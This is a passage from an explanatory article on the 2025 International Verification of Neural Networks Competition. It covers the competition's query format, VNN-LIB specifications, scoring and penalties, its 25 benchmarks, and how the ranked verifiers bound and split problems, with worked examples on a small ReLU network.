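# VNN-COMP 2025: the sixth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition

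## What the competition asks of a verifier, and its rules

Neural network verification means trying to prove mathematically that a trained neural network behaves as required on every input in a stated range. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) is a yearly contest between programs that attempt such proofs. The organisers run all entrants on the same set of problems, on machines of similar cost, and publish a ranking.

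A change to a neural network's input that is too small to notice can alter its output significantly. In *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023) give this as the reason for analysing networks rigorously before using them where safety is at stake. They also give a practical reason for holding a contest, which is that verification programs had become so numerous and specialised that practitioners found it hard to choose one.

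### The query

A tester runs a network on some inputs and looks at the outputs. Each run settles the matter for one input and leaves all the others open. A proof has to cover all of them, and a network small enough to check by hand shows the difference:

h(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), for x between −1 and 1.

ReLU returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose the designer needs the output never to exceed 0.6, so the property is h(x) ≤ 0.6. For x below 0, both ReLU terms are zero and so is h. Between 0 and 0.5, only the first term contributes, and h(x) = x. Above 0.5, both contribute, and h(x) = x − 2(x − 0.5) = 1 − x. The output rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5, then falls to 0 at x = 1, so the property holds. This argument is a proof because the three cases cover every allowed input.

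Tests can miss violations even here. If we lower the limit to 0.45 and test the eleven inputs −1, −0.8, −0.6 and so on up to 1, the largest output is 0.4, so every test passes. Yet h(0.5) = 0.5, and every x strictly between 0.45 and 0.55 breaks the limit. A finer grid would have caught this. With a single input, we could even test all of the roughly two billion 32-bit numbers in the range, but that is infeasible for a network with five inputs, let alone an image classifier with thousands of pixel values.

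In the general form that Brix and colleagues give, the user fixes a set φ of allowed inputs and a set ψ of acceptable outputs. The verifier, meaning the program that takes on the task, must then show for a network N that

for every x in φ, N(x) lies in ψ,

or else produce a counterexample, which is an allowed input with a forbidden output. VNN-COMP turns the statement round and poses it as a search:

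is there an x in φ for which N(x) lies outside ψ?

For the small network, the query is whether there is an x with −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and h(x) > 0.6. The answers have names borrowed from logic solvers. "Sat", short for satisfiable, means that such an x exists, so the property fails, and "unsat" means that none exists, so the property holds. The answer is unsat with the limit at 0.6, but sat with the limit at 0.45, where x = 0.5 is a counterexample. The competition's result tables list sat as "falsified" and unsat as "verified".

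Anyone can confirm a sat answer by running the network once on the counterexample. An unsat answer is a claim about all allowed inputs, so failing to find a counterexample does not prove it, however long the search. A verifier is sound if it never answers unsat when a counterexample exists, and complete if it would settle every problem given enough time. A verifier may also answer "unknown" or run out of time.

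The competition's properties have the same form but involve more numbers. The most familiar is robustness of an image classifier. The allowed inputs are all images whose pixels each differ from a given photograph by at most a small ε, and the network must assign the right class to all of them. The query for a counterexample is a list of alternatives joined by "or": class 1 outscores the right class, or class 2 does, and so on through all the wrong classes. To answer unsat, a verifier has to rule out every alternative.

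### The 2025 edition

VNN-COMP grew out of a 2019 workshop and has taken place every year since 2020. The first edition had no winner. Teams tested their tools on their own computers, which had from 4 to 40 processors, so Brix and colleagues consider the reported results incomparable. The competition introduced standard file formats and machines of equal cost in 2021.

The organisers of the sixth edition opened the call for participation in February 2025, held a rules meeting by video on 3 April and finalised the rules in May. According to the VNN-COMP event page, they moved the deadline for submitting tools from 30 June to 14 July. They presented the results on 22 July in Zagreb at the Symposium on AI Verification (SAIV), which met alongside the Conference on Computer-Aided Verification. Eight teams submitted tools, but one withdrew during the evaluation, so the official report, *The 6th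 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), ranks seven.

In the call for participation, general co-chair Taylor T. Johnson announced a single change from earlier years, which let entrants publish a "competition contribution" in the SAIV proceedings, a paper of four to six pages on their tool or benchmark. The organisers took the idea from SV-COMP, a similar contest for programs that verify ordinary software. The teams behind four of the seven ranked tools (NeuralSAT, NNV, PyRAT and SobolBox) published one, and members of the tool teams reviewed the papers.

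### Files, machines and time limits

A verifier receives a network, a specification and a time limit, which together make an instance. A set of related instances makes a benchmark, the unit of scoring. The participating teams vote on which benchmarks count towards the main ranking.

The network arrives in ONNX, a widely used file format for trained networks. The specification arrives in VNN-LIB, a text format that borrows its syntax from SMT-LIB, the standard language of logic solvers. A specification is a description of a counterexample, not of good behaviour. For the small network, in the version of the format that the 2025 contest used, it comes down to three lines:

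```
(assert (>= X0 -1.0))
(assert (<= X0 1.0))
(assert (> Y0 0.6))
```

X0 stands for the input and Y0 for the output, and a counterexample has to meet all three conditions at once.

Whoever proposes a benchmark also sets its time limits, which can vary by instance but must total no more than six hours. ACAS Xu, a benchmark of 45 small networks that give aircraft turn advice to avoid collisions, has 186 instances of 116 seconds each, for a total 24 seconds under the cap. In 2025, tool startup times ranged from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 14.2 seconds for NNV. The organisers measure these times on trivial networks and adjust the time limits to compensate.

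Each team chooses one of three machine types that the organisers rent from Amazon Web Services:

| Machine | Virtual processors | Memory | Graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| p3.2xlarge | 8 | 61 GB | V100, 16 GB |
| m5.16xlarge | 64 | 256 GB | none |
| g5.8xlarge | 32 | 128 GB | A10G, 24 GB |

In 2022 each of the machines cost around three dollars an hour. The competition therefore compares tools on equal budgets rather than equal hardware, and a team whose method gains nothing from a graphics processor can spend the money on ordinary processors instead. In 2025 four teams chose the g5 machine, three chose the m5 and none chose the p3. CEA-List, the French institute that develops PyRAT, and MathWorks, the maker of the MATLAB software on which CORA and NNV depend, paid for the computing.

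A script must install each tool without human help, including obtaining any software licences. In 2021 the organisers still installed each tool by hand, often after some discussion with its developers. Other scripts prepare the tool for an instance and run the tool on it.

Teams also had to fix their tools' settings before the organisers published the final test sets. So that teams can't see the test instances in advance, the rules on the VNN-COMP home page require benchmark proposers to include a way to generate instances from a random seed. This only partly prevents tuning, because teams may still tune a tool to each benchmark as a whole, and the NNV team writes that it did so. Teams also know the ACAS Xu instances in advance, because the 186 instances are four published properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each.

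### What VNN-LIB 1.0 could not express

The specification format limited what proposers could ask a verifier to check in 2025. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB assumes one network with one input array and one output array, so several proposers rebuilt their networks to fit the format, according to their descriptions in the 2025 report. The LinearizeNN benchmark compares a network's output with a linear function of its input, so its proposers added a connection that copies the input into the output. The proposers of ml4acopf, a benchmark about electrical power grids, needed sines and cosines to state their constraints, but VNN-LIB has neither, so they built that calculation into the network. The proposers of NN4Sys trained one larger network to replace a database index made of several networks in a tree.

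In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object to the related practice of merging several networks into one file before verification, because the merged file is no longer what people deploy. They list further faults in version 1.0. It had no formal grammar, and tools accept mutually incompatible variants of the format. It did not define exactly what mathematical problem a file represents, so nobody could formally prove a verifier correct. It also gave no way to specify the number type. Networks usually run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds, but many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, so their proofs may not hold for the program that runs.

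Matthew Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the new version in December 2025, too late for that year's contest. A file in version 2.0 begins by declaring its networks. It can declare several, each with any number of inputs and outputs, and can refer to values in a network's hidden layers. That makes it possible to compare two runs of the same network. Suppose that someone claims that h never decreases as x grows. After a line with the version number, the query for a counterexample would be:

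```
(declare-network h
  (declare-input A real [1])
  (declare-output B real [1]))
(declare-network h_copy
  (equal-to h)
  (declare-input C real [1])
  (declare-output D real [1]))
(assert (and (>= A[0] -1.0) (<= C[0] 1.0)))
(assert (<= A[0] C[0]))
(assert (> B[0] D[0]))
```

The answer is sat because 0.5 is smaller than 1, but h(0.5) = 0.5 is larger than h(1) = 0. The "equal-to" line marks both declarations as the same network, so the verifier can reuse results about one copy for the other. A similar keyword covers two networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining.

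The new version handles rounding with the word "real" in the example. An author who writes it explicitly allows the verifier to treat the network as a function on exact numbers, and accepts that the result may be unsound for the network as it runs. Roy and colleagues preferred this to excluding the many verifiers that work that way. Some of the old workarounds will remain. The power-grid benchmark, for example, would still have to keep its trigonometry inside the network, because the grammar of version 2.0 has addition, subtraction and multiplication but no sine.

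*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 contest already had a version 2.0 specification. Tools fell back on version 1.0 when they could not read something in the newer version. The organisers want to drop version 1.0 in the next edition.

### Scoring

A correct answer earns 10 points, whether sat or unsat. A wrong answer costs 150. "Unknown", a crash or a timeout earns nothing, and speed within the time limit makes no difference. The organisers add up a tool's points on a benchmark and rescale them so that the best tool there gets 100:

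points = 10 × correct answers − 150 × wrong answers

score = 100 × points ÷ the highest points total of any tool on that benchmark

A tool with a negative total scores 0. The final result is the sum of the benchmark scores.

For example, SobolBox, a tool that samples inputs, verified 118 ACAS Xu instances, falsified 43 and got one wrong. Its 161 correct answers earned 1,610 points and the wrong one lost 150, leaving 1,460. Three tools solved all 186 instances and had 1,860 points each, so SobolBox's score was 100 × 1,460 ÷ 1,860, or 78.5. It would have scored 86.6 if it had given no answer on the instance it got wrong.

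One wrong answer cancels the points from 15 correct ones, so guessing raises a tool's score on average only if the guesses are right more than 15 times in 16, or about 94% of the time.

The rescaling gives every benchmark equal weight, so a mistake matters more on benchmarks with fewer instances. On cersyve, a benchmark about control systems with only 12 instances, the tool CORA gave 11 correct answers and one wrong one, which left it with −40 points and a score of 0. On safeNLP, with 1,080 instances, one wrong answer lowered CORA's score by about 1.4. The score is also relative to the best tool, not to the number of instances, so the winner on the benchmark that the CORA team proposed got 100 for solving 85% of it. A tool that skips a benchmark gets no points for it, and Brix and colleagues concede that this favours tools that support everything and may discourage new teams.

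Almost none of this was new in 2025. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) describes the same points, penalty and machines. The division of the benchmarks into a regular and an extended track was new that year. Neither the 2024 nor the 2025 contest gave a bonus for speed. The 2025 report describes this as a change from previous years, but that sentence is left over from the 2024 report. The penalty was 100 points in 2022 and had risen to 150 by 2024. The 2026 contest kept the same scoring.

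### When tools disagree

To apply the penalty, the organisers need to know which answers are wrong, but for most instances nobody knows the right answer in advance. In 2021 they settled contradictions between tools by majority vote, and that year's top places depended partly on the choice of voting scheme. A majority vote can also go against the only tool that has found a real counterexample.

Since 2022, when tools disagree, a tool that answers sat must supply a counterexample. If the counterexample is valid, the sat answer is correct and every unsat answer on that instance is wrong. If it is missing or invalid, the tool that answered sat is penalised. The organisers check the counterexample by running the network on the submitted input with ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing ONNX files. They ignore the output the tool reported, because some tools left it out or gave a value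 that differed from the replay. In 2025, a dispute arose over how exactly the replayed output must break the property, after some counterexamples held on one machine and failed on another, as Wu (2025) told participants in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*.

No such rule applies to unsat answers, which require no evidence and count as correct unless another tool produces a counterexample. If every entrant declared that h never exceeds 0.45, and none found an input between 0.45 and 0.55, all would collect 10 points. This weakens the deterrent against guessing, because an undetected error earns as much as a proof. A tool gains points on average as long as the chance that its unsat answer is both wrong and found out stays below one in 16. If one in eight of its unsat answers were wrong and rivals exposed half of those errors, it would break even.

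## The 25 benchmarks and how they were chosen

Tool teams, university researchers and an aerospace company proposed benchmarks for the 2025 contest between April and June and discussed them in a public GitHub thread. The teams then voted on which benchmarks to use. Those with votes from at least half of the teams entered the regular track, which decides the main ranking, and those with fewer votes entered the extended track. A benchmark with no votes would not have been scored, but every one got at least one. The regular track had 16 benchmarks and the extended track had 9. Most were not new, and 17 of the 25 have a year from 2022 to 2024 in their names.

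The table groups them by use, with sizes from Kaulen and colleagues. "Inputs" counts the values that may vary.

| Use | Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation and control | ACAS Xu (turn advice) | 13k | 5 | regular |
| | LinearizeNN (aircraft taxiing) | 203k | 4 | regular |
| | Collins-RUL-CNN (wear of aircraft parts) | 60k–262k | 400–800 | regular |
| | cersyve (safety of control systems) | 1k–4k | 2–6 | regular |
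| | LSNC-ReLU (stability of a drone) | 275 | 6 | extended |
| Image recognition | CIFAR-100 | 2.5M–3.8M | 3,072 | regular |
| | TinyImageNet | 3.6M | 9,408 | regular |
| | CORA | 575k–1.1M | 784 or 3,072 | regular |
| | MetaRoom (moving camera) | 466k–7.4M | 5,376 | regular |
| | Dist Shift (distorted digits) | 342k–855k | 792 | regular |
| | cGAN (generated road scenes) | 500k–68M | 5 | regular |
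| | ViT (vision transformers) | 68k–76k | 3,072 | extended |
| | VGGNet16 | 138M | 150,528 | extended |
| | Traffic Signs | 0.9M–1.8M | 2.7k–12k | extended |
| | Yolo (object detection) | – | 8,112 | extended |
| | CCTSDB (traffic signs) | 100k | 2 | extended |
| | Collins Aerospace | 1.8M | 1.2M | extended |
| Computer and power systems | NN4Sys (databases, video streaming) | 33k–37M | 1–308 | regular |
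| | ml4acopf (power grids) | 4k–680k | 22–402 | extended |
| Text and malware | safeNLP | 4k | 30 | regular |
| | MalBeWare | 102k–1.5M | 4k | regular |
| Tests of the verifiers | SAT ReLU | 100–35k | 2–100 | regular |
| | SoundnessBench | 1.7M | 12k | regular |
| | TLL Verify Bench (random lattice networks) | 17k–67M | 2 | regular |
| | ReluSplitter | 13k–625k | 5–3k | extended |

Yolo has no parameter count because the published figures appear to be a copy of those for NN4Sys.

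The most common benchmarks test image classifiers under small pixel changes, but some proposers looked for more realistic sets of inputs. MetaRoom's proposers worked out which images a camera would record if it moved by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turned by a tiny fraction of a degree, and took the lowest and highest value of each pixel. The cGAN benchmark joins two networks. The first draws a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance, and the second estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier must show that the requested and estimated distances roughly agree. The joint network has up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs.

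### What the verifiers have to prove

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. Its five inputs describe the situation of two aircraft, its five outputs score the possible turn advisories, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. One of the ten properties requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. A counterexample is such a situation in which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. When researchers first verified these properties in 2017, the runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025, three tools settled every instance within the time limit of about two minutes.

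The two CIFAR-100 networks sort small colour photographs into 100 classes and have roughly 200 to 300 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network. All 3,072 colour values of a photograph may change slightly at the same time. Each network is tested on 100 images, and the verifier has 100 seconds per image to check all 99 wrong classes.

safeNLP applies the same idea to text, which has no obvious equivalent of a small pixel change. One of its two data sets is about users who ask whether they are talking to a machine, and the other is about medical queries. For each sentence that the network should recognise, the proposers generated variants with altered characters, altered words and new phrasings from a language model. They converted the variants into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning, here 30 per sentence. The smallest box that contains all variants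 of a sentence became the set of allowed inputs. The verifier has to show that a network with 128 hidden neurons gives the right class everywhere in the box. At 20 seconds each, the 1,080 instances use up exactly the six hours that the rules allow.

The box only approximates the ways of saying something. It contains points that no sentence produces, so a counterexample may not correspond to anything a user could type. A new paraphrase may also fall outside the box, so a proof does not cover every wording. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the contest, found counterexamples in 647 of the 1,080 boxes.

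### Benchmarks with known answers

SAT ReLU and SoundnessBench consist of instances whose answers are known in advance, so they can expose a false proof even when no other tool finds a counterexample.

For SAT ReLU, Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated 100 random logic formulas with 2 to 100 variables. Each formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". Fifty of the formulas are satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true, and the other 50 are not. Manino encoded each formula as a network with one hidden layer, so that a counterexample exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

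Such an encoding can use 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause "a or b or not c" fails only if a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1. The term ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 in that case and 0 in the other seven. If the first output is 1 minus the sum of these terms over all clauses, it reaches 1 only when every clause holds. Fractions such as a = 0.5 could also bring it to 1, so a second output has to exclude them. The small network from the opening example can do this, because h(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. A counterexample must then have a first output of at least 1 and a sum of h over all variables equal to zero. This takes one neuron per clause and two per variable, the same numbers as in Manino's networks.

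SoundnessBench tests only whether verifiers are sound. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes how the verifier Marabou reported proofs for the whole ViT benchmark in the 2023 contest, and no entrant could find a counterexample. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

To expose such errors, Zhou and colleagues train networks with counterexamples planted in them. They generate random inputs with random labels and, for half of them, choose a point near the edge of the allowed range where the network should give the wrong label. Training pushes the network towards the wrong answer at the planted point while removing errors everywhere else, and these aims conflict. The wrong answer should win by only a small margin, because a larger one makes the point easier to find. In each round, an attack searches the allowed range for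 other misclassified points, and the network learns to classify them correctly. Fixing new errors tended to bring back old ones, so each round also reuses points the attack found in up to 300 recent rounds. Finally, the researchers run much stronger attacks and discard every planted point these find. The attacks missed 206 of the 260 counterexamples planted in 26 networks.

They then ran four verifiers on the networks. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou reported proofs that could not be right, while PyRAT did not. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because both relied on the software library auto_LiRPA, which mishandled one type of layer. Agreement between two tools is therefore weak evidence if they share code. The library's developers have since fixed the fault.

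The 2025 contest used a separate set of 50 instances built on the same idea. All 50 have a counterexample, so a team that knew this could avoid penalties by never answering unsat. Zhou and colleagues had mixed in ordinary instances to prevent this. The 2026 set appears to include ordinary instances again, since five tools each reported proofs for 14 of its 60 instances and nobody refuted them. The 2025 scoring did not use the known answers of either benchmark, though the organisers want to explore this for future contests.

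### Making old instances harder

Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University proposed ReluSplitter because many existing instances had become so easy or so hard that they no longer distinguished between modern verifiers. Their program rewrites the network in an old instance to make it harder to verify without changing the function it computes.

The difficulty comes from the ReLU neurons. If we fix for each neuron whether its input is positive or negative, the whole network reduces to one linear formula, which is easy to check. But N neurons allow up to 2^N combinations, as *Learning to Split* (2025) explains in a study of how verifiers divide up this search. A neuron is stable if its input has the same sign for every allowed input, and a verifier that notices this has only one case to consider. ReluSplitter makes stable neurons unstable. A simple identity shows that this is possible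 without changing the function:

ReLU(z) = ReLU(2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z))

The two sides are equal for every z, because the expression inside the outer ReLU is just z rewritten. If z always lies between 1 and 3, the neuron on the left is stable, but the two inner neurons on the right switch at z = 2, which gives the verifier two cases instead of one. If this happens to many neurons, the number of cases can double with each one.

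The benchmark contains original instances from ACAS Xu and three image benchmarks, and rewritten instances with three times the time limit. The rewriting does not change the function the network computes, so the added difficulty comes from the verifiers' methods rather than the network's behavior.

### How hard the set proved

α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 of the 2,699 regular instances, or 95%. The 124 that it left open all come from image benchmarks: 71 from CIFAR-100, 27 from CORA, 25 from TinyImageNet and one from MetaRoom. On seven of the 16 regular benchmarks, three or more tools settled everything. In the extended track, α,β-CROWN settled 606 of 749 instances, or 81%.

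The next table shows its results on the benchmarks where it left the largest shares of instances unsolved, alongside the 2026 figures from Ladner and colleagues. Random seeds can change the instances from year to year, so small differences mean little.

| Benchmark | Settled in 2025 | Settled in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | 62.5% | 61.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| ReluSplitter | 77.7% | 100% (new set) |
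| Yolo | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| CORA | 85.0% | 84.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 87.5% | 88.5% |

NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances in 2025, but one of the two published counts of the results excludes 19 of them.

Network size is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 instances on VGGNet16, which has 138 million parameters, but struggled with vision transformers that have fewer than 80,000, though some of the VGGNet16 instances allow only one pixel to change.

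A high share of settled instances can mean that verifiers are strong or that the instances are easy. To help tell these apart, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University entered a deliberately basic tool, SuperSimple, in the 2026 contest. It first runs a standard attack to look for a counterexample. If that fails, it tries to prove the property with CROWN and a refined version of it. CROWN is a bound propagation method that computes, layer by layer, limits that the outputs cannot exceed on the allowed inputs. If the limits are too loose for a proof, SuperSimple returns "unknown" instead of splitting the problem into cases.

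SuperSimple settled 1,551 of that year's 3,373 regular instances, or 46%. More than half of those, 823, came from safeNLP, and it settled 32% of the instances in the other benchmarks. It settled 149 of the 150 MalBeWare instances, so that benchmark hardly measures progress any more. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, it found counterexamples but no proofs.

### How the selection affects the ranking

That last result follows from how the proposers chose the instances. The α,β-CROWN team proposed CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ViT, and removed the instances that basic CROWN, which their own tool builds on, could already prove. This makes a benchmark harder, but it also widens the gaps between tools, because scores are relative to the best tool. If the best tool settles 100 hard instances and another settles 50, the second tool scores 50. Adding 100 easy instances that both can settle would raise its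 score to 75.

It is less clear that the filter favours α,β-CROWN over tools that work differently. It removes instances that α,β-CROWN would have settled anyway and keeps those that are hard for CROWN but might be easy for another method.

For ViT, the team also removed the instances where an attack found a counterexample. The team acknowledges that this leaves very little that could refute a false proof. In 2026 the tool ACT answered unsat on all 200 ViT instances, while α,β-CROWN did so on 123. ACT received full marks because nobody produced a counterexample, but the contest results don't establish whether all its answers were correct.

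The α,β-CROWN team proposed 7 of the 25 benchmarks: these three, NN4Sys, SoundnessBench, Yolo and LSNC-ReLU. Other entrants proposed fewer. Members of the nnenum team proposed cGAN, LinearizeNN and VGGNet16, the CORA team proposed the CORA benchmark, and Nguyen, a member of the NeuralSAT team, co-proposed ReluSplitter.

Four of the seven benchmarks proposed by the α,β-CROWN team are in the regular track. Without them, α,β-CROWN's lead over NeuralSAT would shrink from 137 points to 21 in the first of the two published counts, but the top four would remain α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and CORA, in that order. The smaller lead does not prove that the team chose problems to suit its tool. The 12 remaining benchmarks include all seven that at least three tools solved completely, so there is little room for the best tools' scores to differ. α,β-CROWN also came first on the CORA and ReluSplitter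 benchmarks, which its rivals had proposed.

Some of the rules limit what a team can gain by proposing benchmarks. The vote kept three of the α,β-CROWN team's seven benchmarks out of the main ranking. The files are public, so anyone can inspect or rerun the instances. Each benchmark also carries equal weight; if each instance did instead, safeNLP would make up 40% of the regular track.

The vote probably has its own bias, because teams have good reason to choose benchmarks that their tools can handle. Every regular benchmark except SoundnessBench has results from at least five tools, while the extended benchmarks have results from one to five. The 95% therefore describes performance on problems that most tools already support. In 2026, seven of the nine extended benchmarks moved to the regular track, including ReluSplitter with a new set of instances. α,β-CROWN settled 94% of that year's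 larger and more varied collection.

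## How the seven ranked tools search for a proof or a counterexample

Most of the ranked tools first run a quick search for a counterexample. If they find none, they compute limits that the network's outputs cannot exceed on the allowed inputs. If the limits are too loose to settle the question, they split the problem into smaller cases and compute limits for each one. The tools differ mainly in how they compute the limits and how they organise the cases.

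### The three steps on a small network

The opening example illustrates all three steps. Its network is h(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), with x between −1 and 1, and the property is h(x) ≤ 0.6.

A typical search starts at a random allowed input, calculates which direction increases the output, takes a small step that way and repeats. If the limit were 0.45, a search from x = 0.2 would soon reach the range between 0.45 and 0.55, where h exceeds the limit. A search from x = −0.5 would not move because h is flat there, which is why tools try many starting points. With the limit at 0.6, every search fails, so the tool has to compute bounds.

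The simplest method tracks an interval for each neuron. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5, so h is at most 1 − 2·0 = 1. This bound is too loose to prove the property because it combines the largest value of the first term, which needs x = 1, with the smallest value of the second, which needs x ≤ 0.5.

Linear bounds avoid some of this error because they keep x in the formula. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(x) never rises above the straight line through its two end points:

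ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2

The second term has a minus sign, so here the verifier needs a line that stays below the ReLU. Any line a(x − 0.5) with a slope a from 0 to 1 will do. Together, the two lines give

h(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2a(x − 0.5) = (0.5 − 2a)x + 0.5 + a.

The right-hand side is a straight line in x, so it is largest at one end of the range. It equals 1 − a at x = 1 and 3a at x = −1. The best slope, a = 0.25, makes these two values equal and gives a limit of 0.75, which is better than 1 but still above 0.6.

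The verifier now splits on the sign of x. If x ≤ 0, both ReLU terms are zero and so is h. If x ≥ 0, ReLU(x) is x, and the bound becomes x − 2a(x − 0.5). With a = 0.5 this equals 0.5 for every x. In both cases h stays below 0.6, so the property holds and the answer is unsat. This proof needs two cases instead of the three in the proof by hand, because the linear bound covers both states of the second neuron.

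A verifier can split either the range of an input or the state of a neuron. In this network, splitting on the sign of x does both. Splitting inputs works well for networks with few inputs, such as those in ACAS Xu. Image networks have thousands of inputs, so verifiers usually split neurons instead.

### How α,β-CROWN tightens the bounds

In α,β-CROWN, the 2025 winner, α stands for the slopes. There is one slope for each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative, and the best value for each depends on all the others, so the tool adjusts them together in small gradient steps, much as one trains a network. Any slopes from 0 to 1 give a sound bound, so the tool can stop adjusting them at any time.

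The β stands for multipliers that bring the conditions of a split into the bound. Suppose that the verifier had split on the second neuron, into x ≥ 0.5 and x ≤ 0.5. In the first case, ReLU(x − 0.5) equals x − 0.5, and the bound is

h(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2(x − 0.5) = 1.5 − 1.5x.

Over the full range this reaches 3, at x = −1, which is outside this case. To use the condition x ≥ 0.5, the verifier adds β(x − 0.5) for some β ≥ 0. This term is never negative when x ≥ 0.5, so the sum is still a valid upper limit for this case. With β = 1.5, the x terms cancel and the limit falls from 3 to 0.75. The tool tunes multipliers like β the same way it tunes the slopes.

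In this network, one could discard all x below 0.5. The multipliers also work in deep networks, where a condition on a hidden neuron does not translate into a simple range of inputs.

The limit of 0.75 is still too high, because the line (x + 1)/2 was set before the split, when x could be anything from −1 to 1. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Clip-and-Verify* that verifiers usually keep their first limits on the hidden neurons because recomputing them for every case takes too long. In one example with three hidden layers, a full update can take 10 seconds per case.

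Their method, which the α,β-CROWN team added for the 2025 contest, turns the conditions of a split into linear constraints on the inputs and trims the box of allowed inputs to fit. When x ≥ 0.5, the box shrinks to [0.5, 1]. There the first ReLU is always active, so h(x) = x − 2(x − 0.5) = 1 − x, which is at most 0.5. When x ≤ 0.5, the limit is likewise 0.75 from β alone and 0.5 after trimming. Trimming therefore completes a proof that would otherwise need more splits.

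Zhou, Chavez and colleagues call this relaxed clipping. It needs no full update because the tool has stored a linear formula for each hidden neuron and only has to evaluate it on the smaller box, which takes 0.3 seconds in the same example. Complete clipping keeps the exact constraints and uses multipliers to tighten selected hidden neurons one by one. For a single constraint, the best multiplier is one of a short list of candidates, and the method finds it by sorting. In the researchers' tests, the commercial solver Gurobi was about as accurate but took over 880 times as long per round, even when limited to ten iterations.

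Checking fewer cases does not always take less time. On LSNC, a control benchmark from an earlier contest (different from the LSNC-ReLU of 2025), α,β-CROWN needed 142 million cases without clipping, 92 million with relaxed clipping and 5.3 million with complete clipping. But complete clipping still took 84 seconds in total, compared with 99 for relaxed clipping. On NN4Sys, complete clipping was more than twice as slow as relaxed clipping. It helped most on very hard problems. For one drone controller, α,β-CROWN had found no proof after three days without clipping, but finished in about 22 hours with complete clipping.

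α,β-CROWN also uses cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that link several neurons. In the small network, the second neuron can be active only if the first one is, since x ≥ 0.5 implies x ≥ 0. Bounding each neuron separately loses such facts, and a cutting plane restores them. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues measured what the additions contribute on the 200 CIFAR-100 instances of the 2024 contest, of which at most 168 can be proved:

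| Version | Instances proved |
|---|---|
| Slopes and split multipliers only | 119 |
| With cutting planes | 121 |
| With clipping | 126 |
| With both | 131 |

The basic method thus accounts for most of the proofs, and the newer techniques add about a tenth.

Graphics processors speed up the search because bounding a case consists largely of matrix multiplications, which they can do for many cases at once. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, standard implementations must hold all the weights and bound coefficients in one processor's memory, which limits the size of network they can handle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapt techniques for training large models to spread the load over several processors. For small networks, α,β-CROWN can also pass the whole problem to Gurobi as a mixed-integer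 program, in which a yes-or-no variable represents the state of each uncertain ReLU.

The 2026 results show roughly how much splitting helps. SuperSimple, the basic tool entered that year, uses the same software library as α,β-CROWN and also tunes slopes, but never splits. In the regular track, according to Ladner and colleagues, it found 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs, compared with 1,182 and 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor, so splitting does not explain the whole gap. Still, a simple attack finds most of the counterexamples that the best tool finds, while proofs are harder to find.

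### Learning from failed cases

NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, came second in 2025. Its search method comes from logic solvers. It treats the state of each ReLU, active or inactive, as a true-or-false variable. It assigns states one at a time and uses bounds to check whether a counterexample is still possible. If not, it finds which assignments caused the conflict and records a rule against that combination, a technique called conflict-driven clause learning.

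In the small network, NeuralSAT might first assume that the first neuron is inactive. Then x ≤ 0 and h = 0, so no counterexample is possible whatever the second neuron's state. The tool records the rule that the first neuron must be active. It then finds that h is at most 0.5 when that neuron is active, so it answers unsat. The rule saves no work in this example, but in a network with thousands of neurons, a rule learned from a conflict among three of them excludes that combination in every remaining branch.

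Verifiers normally discard these rules after answering a query. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* proposes keeping them for related queries on the same network, and the method works with any verifier that uses branch and bound.

The NeuralSAT team stresses that its tool needs no tuning for individual benchmarks, while the developers of PyRAT and NNV choose different methods for different benchmarks. NeuralSAT has relied on auto_LiRPA, the library the winner also uses, to compute bounds, so it is less independent of the winner than its search suggests.

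### Zonotopes

PyRAT and CORA, which came third and fourth, represent the neurons' possible values as a zonotope. A zonotope is the set of all points you can reach by starting at a centre and adding fixed vectors, each scaled by a multiplier between −1 and 1. The same multiplier can affect several neurons, so the zonotope captures how their values vary together.

For the small network, let e1, e2 and e3 be three such unknowns, and let x = e1. The ReLU terms become

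ReLU(x) = 0.25 + 0.5·e1 + 0.25·e2

ReLU(x − 0.5) = 0.0625 + 0.25·e1 + 0.1875·e3

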